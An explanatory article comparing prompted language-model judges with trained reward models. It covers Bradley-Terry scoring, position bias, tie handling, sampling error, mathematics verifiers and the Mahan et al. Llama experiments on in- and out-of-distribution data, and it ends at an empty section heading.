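# Prompted language models compared with trained reward models as judges of response quality

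## How a prompted model and a trained reward model judge a response

A judge is a model that assesses the responses of other language models. Human assessment is slow and expensive, so developers use judges to rank chatbots, to pick the highest-scoring of N sampled responses (best-of-N), and to supply the reward when they train another model, the policy, by reinforcement learning.

A developer can prompt an existing language model to judge how good a response is, and read the verdict from its answer or its output probabilities. This is a training-free judge, which much of the literature calls "LLM-as-a-judge". Alternatively, the developer can train a language model on responses that people or programs have labelled as better or worse, or as correct or incorrect, to produce a reward model. The backbone of either kind of judge is the language model it is built on, before any training for judging.

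Someone with a language model and some preference data can either train a judge or prompt the model to act as one. According to *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of judges that compare websites, an off-the-shelf model offers the abilities of the strongest systems and needs no data or training hardware, while a reward model with enough training data from the same domain can be more accurate and cheaper to run. The survey *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) reports that prompted judges often do worse than fine-tuned ones on reasoning tasks. But a gap between two judges can also have causes other than training, such as a larger backbone, a better prompt, or the way ties were counted.

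### The scalar reward model

A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called its hidden representation, and a final layer converts that list into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A scalar reward model replaces the final layer with one that maps the hidden representation of a prompt x and a response y to a single number, r(x, y). *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) writes this score as the inner product of the hidden representation and a single learned vector.

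Preference data contain no such numbers. They record only that an annotator liked one response better than another. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ better than y₂) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

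Training then adjusts the backbone and the new layer together to minimise the average of −ln sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset, where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected.

Suppose the prompt asks how long a 150 km drive takes at 60 km/h. Response A answers 2 hours 30 minutes. Response B divides correctly, gets 2.5, and reports 2 hours 50 minutes. A partly trained reward model gives A a score of 1.8 and B a score of 0.6. The difference is 1.2, so the model's probability that A is better is sigmoid(1.2), or about 0.77. If the annotator chose A, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26. If the annotator mistakenly chose B, the loss is 1.46 and training shifts the scores in B's favour. With A as the annotator's choice, once the gap in favour of A reaches 3, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05, so a pair the model already ranks confidently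 in the annotator's order has little further effect on training.

The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.8 and 100.6 would give the same result as any other pair 1.2 apart, so a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed meaning by itself. When the labels record correctness instead of preference, as they often do in mathematics, developers commonly train the model as a classifier, and its score estimates the probability that a solution is correct. In both cases, the trained model scores each response separately, in a single pass, without generating any text.

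### Three ways of asking

A training-free judge needs no new layer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, print prompts for three common forms, and all three work on the driving pair. (The numbers below are invented for illustration, like the scores above.)

The first is the Yes-probability. The prompt contains the question and one response, and asks for a one-word answer on whether the response is correct or good. The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as its next token. If that is 0.83 for response A and 0.62 for response B, then A wins. The written answer alone would be "Yes" for both, which would leave them tied. The technique dates back to at least 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues used it under the name P(True). The score doesn't always carry much information. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested it on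 GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and found it far less informative than a measure of how improbable the answer's tokens were under the same verifier model.

In pairwise judging, one prompt contains both responses and a question about which is better. The judge can name the winner in text, or one can read the probabilities it gives to the tokens that stand for each response, such as 0.70 for "A". The wording of the question affects how the answer should be read. Li and colleagues ask whether Response 2 is better than Response 1, and they instruct the judge to answer "NO" if Response 2 is worse or equally good. A program that reads every "NO" as a vote for Response 1 would therefore count ties as wins for Response 1.

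The third form is the 1-to-10 score. Like the Yes-probability, it is pointwise judging, because the model sees one response at a time. Both driving answers might get an 8, but the probabilities the model assigns to each score can still separate them. If it gives 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% for A, and 30%, 60% and 10% for B, the weighted averages are 8.2 and 7.8, so A ranks higher. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average with the single most likely score, and made the same comparison in pairwise judging. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and test set.

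In any of these forms, the model can write out its reasoning before the verdict, and one can average several sampled judgments. The compute needed for pairwise judging grows quickly with the number of responses. Eight responses need eight pointwise judgments, but 56 pairwise ones if the judge sees every pair in both orders. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training a policy with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same computing resources.

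### Training the model to answer

In use, a trained generative reward model works the same way as a prompted judge. It receives a prompt, may write some reasoning, and ends with a verdict token. It differs in having been trained to judge. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a prompted pairwise judge on preference data with the ordinary next-token loss, so that the labelled winner became the more probable verdict. On the driving pair, where "A" is the labelled winner, a model that gives "A" a probability of 0.70 has a loss of −ln 0.70, about 0.36, and training raises that probability. This method does not use the Bradley-Terry formula or assume that each response has a score of its own.

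Training a judge to reason before giving a verdict is harder, because preference data contain verdicts but no reasoning. Mahan and colleagues had the model write its own reasoning, kept the samples that ended in the labelled verdict, and trained on those. They also tried a version that learns from the contrast between reasoning that led to right and wrong verdicts. Another option is to train on reasoning from a stronger model. The reasoning judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* were trained first by distillation, meaning imitation of another model's outputs, and then by reinforcement learning.

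A trained judge is harder to compare with its untrained backbone when a stronger model wrote the reasoning it was trained on. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on verifications written by the much stronger GPT-4o, which was shown the correct solutions. Such a judge has learned from GPT-4o as well as from the labels, so its advantage over the same small model with a prompt reflects both.

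The terms for these judges do not make clear which ones are trained to judge. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "generative verifier" for a trained model. They fine-tuned language models on correct and incorrect solutions to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an answer is correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Their reasoning version averages this probability over multiple sampled rationales, usually 32. They compared these verifiers with LLM-as-a-judge, which they describe as simply prompting an off-the-shelf model, and the trained verifiers performed better in their mathematics and string-manipulation experiments.

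Some later papers use the term "generative verifier" for models that were prompted to verify but not trained to do so. Li and colleagues list "Generative Verifier" among their training-free baselines and credit it to Zhang and colleagues, but they use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a Yes/No prompt. Outperforming this baseline therefore doesn't show that a method outperforms the model Zhang and colleagues trained. *Variation in Verification* (2025) also applies the term to prompted models, and notes that current practice often uses strong closed models for this. Singhi and colleagues distinguish the prompted judge, "GenRM-Base", from the fine-tuned one, "GenRM-FT". When a paper doesn't use labels like these, readers need to check whether the judge's weights were updated.

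### Counting how often a judge is right

The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled response pairs in which the judge prefers the response labelled better. Guessing gives 50%. Razin and colleagues define it as the average score over all pairs, where a pair scores 1 if r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻), ½ if the two are equal, and 0 otherwise. Several details of how the measure is applied can change a result by more than the difference being measured.

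**Position bias** is a judge's tendency to favour the first or second response regardless of content. It affects both prompted and trained judges that read two responses together. A scalar reward model can't have it because it scores each response separately. A judge that always picks the first response would be 100% accurate if the better response always came first, and 0% accurate if it always came second.

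When responses are similar, real judges can choose by position surprisingly often. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, gave four judges pairs of news summaries of nearly equal length, in both orders, and forced a choice. The judges contradicted themselves by picking the same slot both times on between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. The favored slot depended largely on the prompt's layout and was usually the one next to the article. The summaries in each pair were hard to separate, so these rates are probably higher than on an ordinary test set. Adding an "Equal" option and a step of reflection on separate criteria cut disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65%.

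Other measurements of order bias differ widely from model to model. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, swapped the order of 1,120 answer pairs and counted the verdicts that failed to reverse accordingly. The rate was 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 order-dependent verdicts for Claude-Haiku-4.5, of which 794 favored the second position both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent verdicts, of which 68 favored the second position both times. Because the bias varies this much, no fixed correction will work for all judges.

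The remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, but there is more than one way to combine the two verdicts. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* averages the accuracy of the two passes, so a judge that always picks the first response scores 50%. Another method is to average the probabilities before taking a verdict. If the judge gives response A 0.70 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, the written verdicts conflict, but the average is 0.575 and A wins. The choice of method can affect accuracy considerably. Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a pairwise judge on RewardBench, a public set of labelled response pairs. With the same prompt and test pairs, they measured 56.7% when they combined the two most likely verdicts and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities first.

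A judge's accuracy also depends on how ties are counted. If a judge gives the same score to both responses in 60% of pairs and gets 70% of the rest right, it is right on 0.70 × 40% = 28% of all pairs. Counting ties as errors makes its accuracy 28%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Counting each tie as half a point, the average for a coin toss, makes its accuracy 58%.

The rule for scoring ties affects prompted models almost exclusively. A scalar reward model hardly ever ties because it outputs numbers with many decimals, whereas a model that writes whole-number scores ties often. Wang and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 9 and took the most likely one. GPT-4o tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 35%. The Llama judge scored 72.2% with half credit for ties, but would have scored about 55% if ties had counted as errors. With scores from 1 to 99, the Llama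 judge still tied on 24% of pairs, and GPT-4o tied slightly more often than before. Averaging over the score probabilities worked better. It picked the better response on 69% of the pairs that the Llama judge had tied and raised its overall accuracy to 79.3%. If the reported accuracy of a pointwise prompt is very low, especially if it is below 50%, the first thing to suspect is that ties were counted as errors.

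**Sampling error** limits how small a difference between judges can be and still be meaningful. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy on 1,000 pairs, that is 1.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends nearly 3 points either way. On the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench, the standard error is about 0.8 points. Singhi and colleagues ran their main mathematics experiments on 128 problems, where the share solved has a standard error of about 4 points if 70% are solved. Judging each pair in both orders does not double n, because the two verdicts are not independent. When two judges see the same pairs, the difference in their accuracy and its standard error depend on the pairs that exactly one of them gets right. If on 1,000 pairs the first judge alone is right 70 times and the second alone 50 times, the first leads by 2 points with a standard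 error of 1.1, which is at most weak evidence that it is more accurate.

Comparisons of judging methods can mislead if they leave out computation. Singhi and colleagues compared a fine-tuned verifier with a plain majority vote among sampled solutions to competition mathematics problems. The verifier matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions, so it looked efficient by that measure. But it wrote up to 32 verifications per solution, and once they counted that work, the verifier needed eight times as much computation as the vote to match it. Comparisons between judges also need to account for computation. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found that letting a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge reason before judging multiplied its computation by about 1.5 to 2.5, depending on the category of RewardBench.

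Human labels are also inconsistent. Feng and colleagues cite agreement between human annotators of only 66% and 63% in two well-known collections, and when they gave people their own order-swap test, people gave inconsistent verdicts on 33% of pairs from complex tasks. A reward model can learn the habits of the annotators who labelled its training data. If the same annotators labelled the test data, part of the reward model's lead over a prompted model may come from matching those habits rather than from judging quality better.

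A fair comparison would therefore give both judges the same backbone, the same test pairs, the same rule for response order and ties, and similar computation per judgment. Ideally, both would also have had equal exposure to data like the test data. Training makes some difference in exposure unavoidable, so the experiment would report results on test data that resemble the training data (in-distribution) separately from results on test data that do not (out-of-distribution). The labels would come from a source with no special tie to either judge.

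## Mathematics: choosing the correct solution among many

In mathematics, the labels depend little on taste. When a problem has a definite final answer, a program can compare each solution's answer with the known one. Researchers can then sample many solutions, let a judge pick one, and count how often the pick is correct. Some labels will still be wrong, because a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and the program can fail to recognise a right answer written in an unusual form.

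### The 2024 experiment

An early comparison, by Zhang and colleagues, had four main judges:

- A discriminative verifier, which is a scalar reward model for correctness. It outputs a score r between 0 and 1, and its training minimises −ln r for each correct solution and −ln(1 − r) for each incorrect one (the cross-entropy loss).
- A direct generative verifier, the trained Yes/No model described earlier.
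- A reasoning verifier, the version that writes step-by-step checks first and averages over 32 of them.
- A prompted judge with no training. It also writes 32 step-by-step checks, and the majority verdict counts.

The last two judges write the same number of checks but combine them differently. Majority verdicts tie far more easily than average probabilities, which may partly explain why the prompted judge does worse.

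Two of the tasks involve strings: joining the last letters of a list of words, and sorting words alphabetically. The training lists had two to four words and the test lists five or six. Checking such answers is mechanical, so a program generated error-free reasoning for the training data.

For GSM8K, the grade-school problems, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems and kept up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones per problem. Asking Gemini 1.0 Pro to check each solution, and keeping the checks that ended in the right verdict, produced poor training data because a guess is right half the time. So they also showed Gemini a reference solution that reached the correct answer, which made errors easier to find. The verifier learned from these checks without seeing the reference. Apart from the reference, the prompt for writing the checks is almost word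 for word the same as the prompted judge's, so the reasoning verifier in effect learned to write what a prompted judge would write if it had a correct solution.

The third test was MATH500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. The verifiers had trained only on GSM8K.

| | String tasks | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone of the trained verifiers | Gemma-2B | Gemma2-9B | Gemma2-9B |
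| Prompted judge | Gemma-2B | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Problems solved with one solution and no judge | 5% | 73% | 28% |
| Problems solved when the reasoning verifier picks | 45.3% | 93.4% | 44.6% |

These gains are measured against solutions taken without any judge, so the 40-point jump on string tasks is not the gap between a trained judge and a prompted one. Zhang and colleagues give the prompted judge's scores only in charts, without exact figures for how far it fell behind the trained verifiers.

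One example in the paper shows what written reasoning can add. Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He pays $10 a month for Netflix, and he gets Hulu and Disney Plus, normally $10 each, at 20% off for bundling. The solution under test takes the discount off $10 instead of $20, so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and calculates a saving of $42 instead of $34. The discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning verifier rejected the step that priced the bundle, recomputed the price as $16, and gave a final score of 0.0015. Both verifiers were trained, so the example illustrates the effect of reasoning rather than training. The prompted judge also reasons, but the paper does not show its verdict on this problem.

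In one of the less clear-cut examples, a solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and concludes that someone spent 12% of her time editing. The reasoning verifier gave the solution 0.25, while the discriminative verifier gave it 0.84. The reasoning verifier reached the right verdict, but its printed check also marks a correct step as wrong.

All the judges chose from the same candidate solutions, but on GSM8K and MATH500 they differed in backbone as well as training. The prompted judge was Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the trained verifiers were built on Gemma models. This difference should have favoured the prompted judge, since Zhang and colleagues describe Gemini 1.0 Pro as more capable than the Gemma models. Yet even their fine-tuned Gemma-2B reasoning verifier beat it on GSM8K. A better backbone therefore can't explain the trained verifiers' lead, but the experiment doesn't show how much training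 would have improved Gemini.

Two other differences may have contributed to the gap. The prompted judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro, was checking GSM8K solutions it had written itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gain little from verifying their own solutions and often more from verifying those of another model family. The trained verifiers had also seen thousands of GSM8K problems and been trained to write correct solutions to them, which improved their judging. Their lead on MATH500 suggests that familiarity with GSM8K does not fully explain their advantage.

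On the string tasks, Gemma-2B wrote the solutions, acted as the prompted judge, and was the starting point for the trained verifiers. Training clearly helped, but a model that solves 5% of the problems is unlikely to judge them well when prompted, and developers can rarely get error-free reasoning to train on.

The trained judge's output format, text or a number, mattered less. The direct Yes/No verifier performed as well as the discriminative one or slightly better. On college mathematics questions from the MMLU exam collection, a single solution was right 47.6% of the time. The solution chosen from 32 candidates was right 53.0% of the time with the discriminative verifier and 56.1% with the reasoning verifier.

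### One untrained model, several ways of scoring

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, used the same model to score solutions in different ways. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had not been trained for judging. As a judge, it gave each solution up to 5 points. As a verifier, it checked the steps and answered "Yes" or "No", and the score came from the probability of that answer.

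The paper's own proposal, confidence, is the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of the final answer, given the problem and the solution's reasoning. Computing it doesn't involve asking the model about quality. If the answer is 34, and the model gives "3" a probability of 0.9 and then "4" a probability of 0.8, the confidence is 0.85. The paper also tests perplexity, which depends on the probabilities of all the tokens in the solution.

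On MATH500, the same model wrote 16 solutions per problem. Each score was used either to pick one solution or to weight a vote among the final answers. RewardMATH tests judges more directly. For each problem, the judge has to find the one correct solution among nine incorrect ones, which come from a mix of 14 models. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Score from the untrained model | MATH500, best of 16 | MATH500, weighted vote | RewardMATH |
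|---|---|---|---|
| 5-point judge | 64.0% | 78.2% | 13.3% |
| Yes/No verifier | 67.4% | 78.8% | 16.6% |
| Perplexity | 55.8% | 79.0% | 2.1% |
| Confidence | 72.2% | 79.2% | 27.1% |

A plain majority vote, with no judge, solved 78.2% of MATH500. None of the four scores came near that when used to pick a single solution. Weighting the vote by the scores improved it by at most five problems out of 500, well within sampling error. The two prompted judges' picks were also less accurate than the model's ordinary answers, which Du and colleagues put at 71.2%. That comparison may be somewhat unfair, because they sampled the 16 solutions at a high temperature, which tends to make individual solutions less reliable.

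The 5-point judge's prompt was unsuitable because it awards points for relevance, organisation and being written "from an AI Assistant's perspective", but does not tell the judge to check whether the answer is correct. Du and colleagues also observed that this judge tended to give high scores, and that its whole-number scores led to ties. Its result is therefore a poor guide to how well the model could judge with a better prompt.

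Ten trained scalar reward models scored between 5.0% and 37.3% on RewardMATH. The untrained Yes/No verifier beat four of them, and confidence beat eight. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the untrained model, confidence reached 40.2%, higher than any of the ten. Most of these reward models are general-purpose models with different backbones, so their low scores may be due more to how little mathematics they learned than to reward-model training itself.

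One of the ten has the same backbone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Du and colleagues trained it to classify solutions it had sampled itself as correct or incorrect, and it scored 6.8%, below both prompted versions of the model. That is worse than guessing, so its errors were systematic. It had been trained on one model's solutions and then had to rank those of 14 others. The 2.1% score for perplexity suggests a related problem, because the correct solutions in RewardMATH seem to be written in a style to which this model assigns lower probability than to that of the wrong ones.

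Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one, gave a much better result on the same data. Du and colleagues applied it to the pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with the largest differences in confidence. The model's confidence score found the correct solution 27.1% of the time before training, 36.0% after one round and 38.7% after two. So on one backbone and one dataset, a classifier did worse than the untrained judges and a DPO-trained model did much better, which means that knowing a judge was trained is not enough to predict whether it will beat an untrained one.

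### The gap in 2026

Training a verifier usually still helps when the prompted and trained verifiers share a backbone. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used Qwen3-8B both to solve problems and to verify the solutions. The verifier accepts a solution or rejects it with written feedback, and the solver revises, for up to 20 rounds. The mathematics test used competition problems that Qwen3-8B solves less than 20% of the time. On the ones it sometimes solves, final accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On the hardest science problems, untrained verification raised accuracy from 1.5% to 2.1%, while trained verification raised it to 21.0%.

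The training method resembles the 2024 reference trick but does not use a second model. Qwen3-8B is given the reference solution and writes feedback, and a copy of the model learns to produce the same feedback without the reference. Training only on whether verdicts were correct brought little improvement.

The loop's results depend on more than judging, since better feedback also helps the solver. When Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verdicts with correct ones, feedback from the trained verifier still added 3.2 points over feedback from the untrained one. Training also improved the verdicts. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the proportion of accepted solutions that were correct was three to five times as high with the trained verifier.

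*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) is closer to the original setting. It uses reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to select one of several candidate solutions given together. The trained model consistently did better than majority voting and than prompting without this training, with larger gains in mathematics than in code.

Training does not help every model much. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained Qwen3 models to judge single solutions without a reference answer. The 32-billion-parameter model became 10% more accurate, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model hardly improved. The test data resembled the training data, so the gain on unfamiliar solutions could be smaller. The small model judged its own solutions one at a time, which may be harder to learn than choosing among several side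 by side.

With a weak prompted judge, generating more candidates can also fail to improve accuracy. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports best-of-N results on MATH500 for a prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a trained reward model that scores each step of a solution. When the number of candidates rose from 32 to 128, the accuracy of the prompted judge's picks fell from 53.0% to 51.0%, while the reward model's rose from 65.2% to 70.2%. The two models are the same size and from the same family, but the reward model comes from the family's mathematics branch, so training to judge is not the only difference between them.

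Newer prompted models do much better against existing reward models. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 reasoning questions, more than half of them mathematical, each with one correct and one incorrect response, as labelled by human annotators. Without a reference answer, a prompted Qwen3-32B classified 78.9% of the responses correctly, and Qwen3-4B 74.4%. Four general-purpose reward models, which compared the two responses to each question, scored between 62.4% and 69.6%. Two domain-specific ones scored 75.9% and 78.0%.

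The prompted models judged single responses here and the reward models judged pairs, but their percentages can be compared directly. Let a be the share of correct responses that a Yes/No judge accepts, and b the share of incorrect ones. Half the responses in the set are correct, so the judge's accuracy on single responses is ½(a + 1 − b). On a pair, the judge is right if it accepts only the correct response, wrong if it accepts only the incorrect one, and tied otherwise. With half credit for ties, its pairwise accuracy is also ½(1 + a − b). So a 32-billion-parameter model that was not trained as a judge matched the best of the six reward models, though the two had different backbones.

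With a reference answer, a judge has to decide whether two answers are equivalent instead of finding errors, and a prompted model often needs no extra training to do this. In Yan and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B scored 95.8% when given the reference, while the best specially trained verifier scored 94.0%. Aggarwal and colleagues tested judges on 168 answers that are hard to compare, such as equations and matrices. A prompted Qwen3-4B agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, slightly more often than a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter verifier (91.7%).

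Yan and colleagues also built a harder set from responses on which five prompted models had disagreed. On this set, a trained 3-billion-parameter verifier scored 84.6% and a prompted Qwen3-4B scored 72.4%. Three of the five models were from the Qwen family, so the selection probably puts other Qwen models at some disadvantage. A prompted gpt-oss-120b and a trained 32-billion-parameter verifier tied for the highest score, 87.9%.

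Proofs are harder to judge, because a correct conclusion does not show that the argument is valid. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, with no specific training as a judge, accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 94.0% of valid proofs but rejected only 49.0% of flawed ones. GPT-5.5's rejection rate for flawed proofs fell to 55.1% when only rejections with a correct explanation were counted.

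*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found higher accuracy on olympiad problems. Accuracy was the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The six models, used without further training, scored from 76.6% (Qwen3.5-35B) to 87.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The choice of prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did. A strict step-by-step prompt led judges to reject many valid proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's score by as much as 27.3 points.

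The smaller models more often accepted flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated the faulty argument and approved it, or supplied a missing step without counting the gap as an error. One prompt makes use of the second tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and to mark it incorrect if the repair is more than trivial. Naik and colleagues combined 12 calls that used eight different prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the calls did. On one of the three test sets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above the frontier models.

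Neither study of proofs includes a trained verifier, so they don't show how much training would add. The combined judge also relied on labelled data, although its model's weights stayed the same. An automated search tuned its prompts and voting threshold on 200 graded proofs, and Naik and colleagues used another 400 to choose the final version.

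## One Llama model, prompted and trained, on familiar and unfamiliar data

Most of the mathematics comparisons used different underlying models for the prompted and trained judges. Mahan and colleagues removed that difference in 2024 by building every judge on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested each judge both on pairs similar to the training data and on pairs from other sources. The trained reward models did better on the similar pairs. On pairs from other sources, the prompted judge at least matched the Bradley-Terry model in one experiment and beat it by a wide margin in the other.

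### The judges and their training data

Two of the judges used the Llama model without further training. Each received a prompt with the user's question, two responses, and an instruction to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. One judge answered "A" or "B" immediately. The other wrote a short comparison before answering, and its final verdict was the majority vote of 32 samples.

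The trained judges were:

- A Bradley-Terry scalar reward model.
- PairRM, a reward model that reads both responses together and compares them numerically.
- A trained verdict token: the verdict-only prompt, with the model fine-tuned on the labelled winners.
- Two judges that learned from their own reasoning in the ways described earlier, one by imitating the samples that reached the labelled verdict and one by DPO on right and wrong samples. Each judged a third of the training pairs, trained on the results, and moved on to the next third.
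- A judge that learned from explanations of a known winner. A model saw which response had won and explained why, and the judge learned to write such explanations without seeing the label.

Mahan and colleagues trained each of these separately on two datasets, UltraFeedback and UltraInteract. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs on general instruction following. Its labels come from GPT-4, so a judge trained on them learns GPT-4's preferences and gets credit on the test pairs for matching them. UltraInteract covers multi-step problems in mathematics, code and logic. The out-of-distribution test was RewardBench, whose four categories are chat, hard chat, reasoning and safety.

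### Where the prompt loses and where it catches up

| Judge | UltraFeedback test pairs | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback training | UltraInteract test pairs | RewardBench reasoning, after UltraInteract training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, verdict only | 52.3% | 60.6% | – | – |
| Prompt, reasoning first | 67.8% | 77.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Bradley-Terry | 73–74% | about 75% (inferred) | about 94% | below 50% |
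| PairRM | 73–74% | below 78.9% | about 94% | at most 70.8% |
| Trained verdict token | 73–74% | 78.9% | – | 70.8% |
| Own reasoning, imitation | 67.4% | 77.1% | 80.1% | – |
| Own reasoning, DPO | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Explanations of a known winner | 73.2% | 69.5% | 90.8% | – |

(The two prompts had no training on either dataset. Dashes mark scores that the paper does not state in figures.)

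The Bradley-Terry models' overall RewardBench scores appear only in charts, but they can be estimated from the abstract, which says the trained reasoning judge beats Bradley-Terry models by 10 to 45% on out-of-distribution data. These percentages are relative, as one can check against the other scores. Dividing 81.9 by 1.10 gives about 75% for the Bradley-Terry model trained on UltraFeedback. The DPO judge trained on UltraInteract scored 79.2% on RewardBench overall, and dividing that by 1.45 gives about 55% for the Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data.

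The paper also gives two overall scores for the prompted judge, 75.2% in one place and 77.8% in another. The higher score fits the rest of the results. The judge scored 76.6% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs and 78.0% on the others, so its overall score can't be as low as 75.2%.

The prompted model trailed the Bradley-Terry model by about 6 points on UltraFeedback pairs but was probably 2 or 3 points ahead on RewardBench. The reversal was much larger after training on UltraInteract. The Bradley-Terry model led by about 25 points on pairs like its training data, but scored below 50% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, where the prompted model scored 76.6%. Those reasoning pairs involve mathematics and code, as UltraInteract does, so even a fairly modest change of data made the trained model fail.

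On the remaining RewardBench pairs, which have little to do with UltraInteract, the model that was only prompted scored highest of all the judges, at 78.0%. The DPO judge scored 75.0%.

Training on UltraFeedback transferred better. On chat, hard chat and reasoning, the trained verdict token roughly matched the DPO judge. But on safety, the DPO judge scored 91.0%, while PairRM, the best of the judges that did not reason, scored 81.8%.

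One UltraFeedback-style question shows what training could correct. A user asks for the names of two ocean animal species. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B lists sharks, whales and dolphins as common ocean animals. The prompted judge went through its list of criteria, repeatedly cited B's greater detail, and chose B. The DPO judge also noted that A lacked detail, but it chose A because the user had asked for two species. The prompt includes depth and level of detail among its criteria, so the prompted judge was arguably following its instructions.

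A better prompt might have narrowed the gap. The verdict-only prompt scored 52.3% on UltraFeedback, hardly better than guessing, and Mahan and colleagues don't describe judging the pairs in both orders. Wang and colleagues got 79.3% on RewardBench from the same untrained Llama model by averaging pointwise scores. That is above every judge in Mahan and colleagues' first RewardBench column except the DPO one.

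The reasoning judges also used more computation. They wrote 32 comparisons per pair, while a Bradley-Terry model reads each response once. After the third round of training on UltraFeedback, the DPO judge scored 82.6% on RewardBench with 32 votes but 79.2% with one, which was barely ahead of the judge trained to output only a verdict token.

### Is the scalar head to blame?

One plausible reason for a scalar reward model to suffer more on unfamiliar data is that its output layer is new. Whatever that layer encodes about quality has to come from the training pairs, which show which response won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the risk that, if many of the winners are detailed or polite, the model will reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. A judge that answers in text keeps its original output layer and reads the criteria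 in its prompt. If it reasons first, its verdict also depends on what it has just written about the two responses.

Mahan and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their Bradley-Terry model and their model trained to output a verdict token share a backbone, training data and a learning rate. But besides having a different output layer, the verdict-token model sees both responses at once and reads written criteria. Isolating the effect of the scalar head would require changing it while keeping those two conditions the same.

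Some of their results suggest that the scalar head is not solely to blame. The model trained to output a verdict token has no scalar head, yet after training on UltraInteract it scored 70.8% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, almost 6 points below the prompted model without training. The judge trained on explanations of a known winner did worse, even though it writes out its reasoning. With UltraFeedback, its RewardBench score fell from 75.8% after one round of training to 69.5% after three. With UltraInteract, it ended at 58.2%.

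Mahan and colleagues suspect that these explanations differ too much from what the model would write itself, so the judge learns to produce them on familiar pairs but makes more mistakes on new ones. The learning rate may also have contributed, since it was 20 times as high for this judge as for the others. But they saw a similar drop when they used reasoning from the larger Llama-3.1-70B for the first round of imitation training. Over three rounds, that judge's RewardBench score fell from 77.1% to 63.4%, while its UltraFeedback score stayed near 70%.

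*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) supports this. It reports that judges with three different architectures gave similar results after training on the same data, and concludes that fine-tuning on a single task turned them all into classifiers for that task. Narrow training data therefore seems to matter at least as much as output format. The DPO judge shows that a trained judge can avoid most of the loss in performance, though it also scored slightly below the prompted, untrained model outside reasoning.

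### Newer responses and new questions

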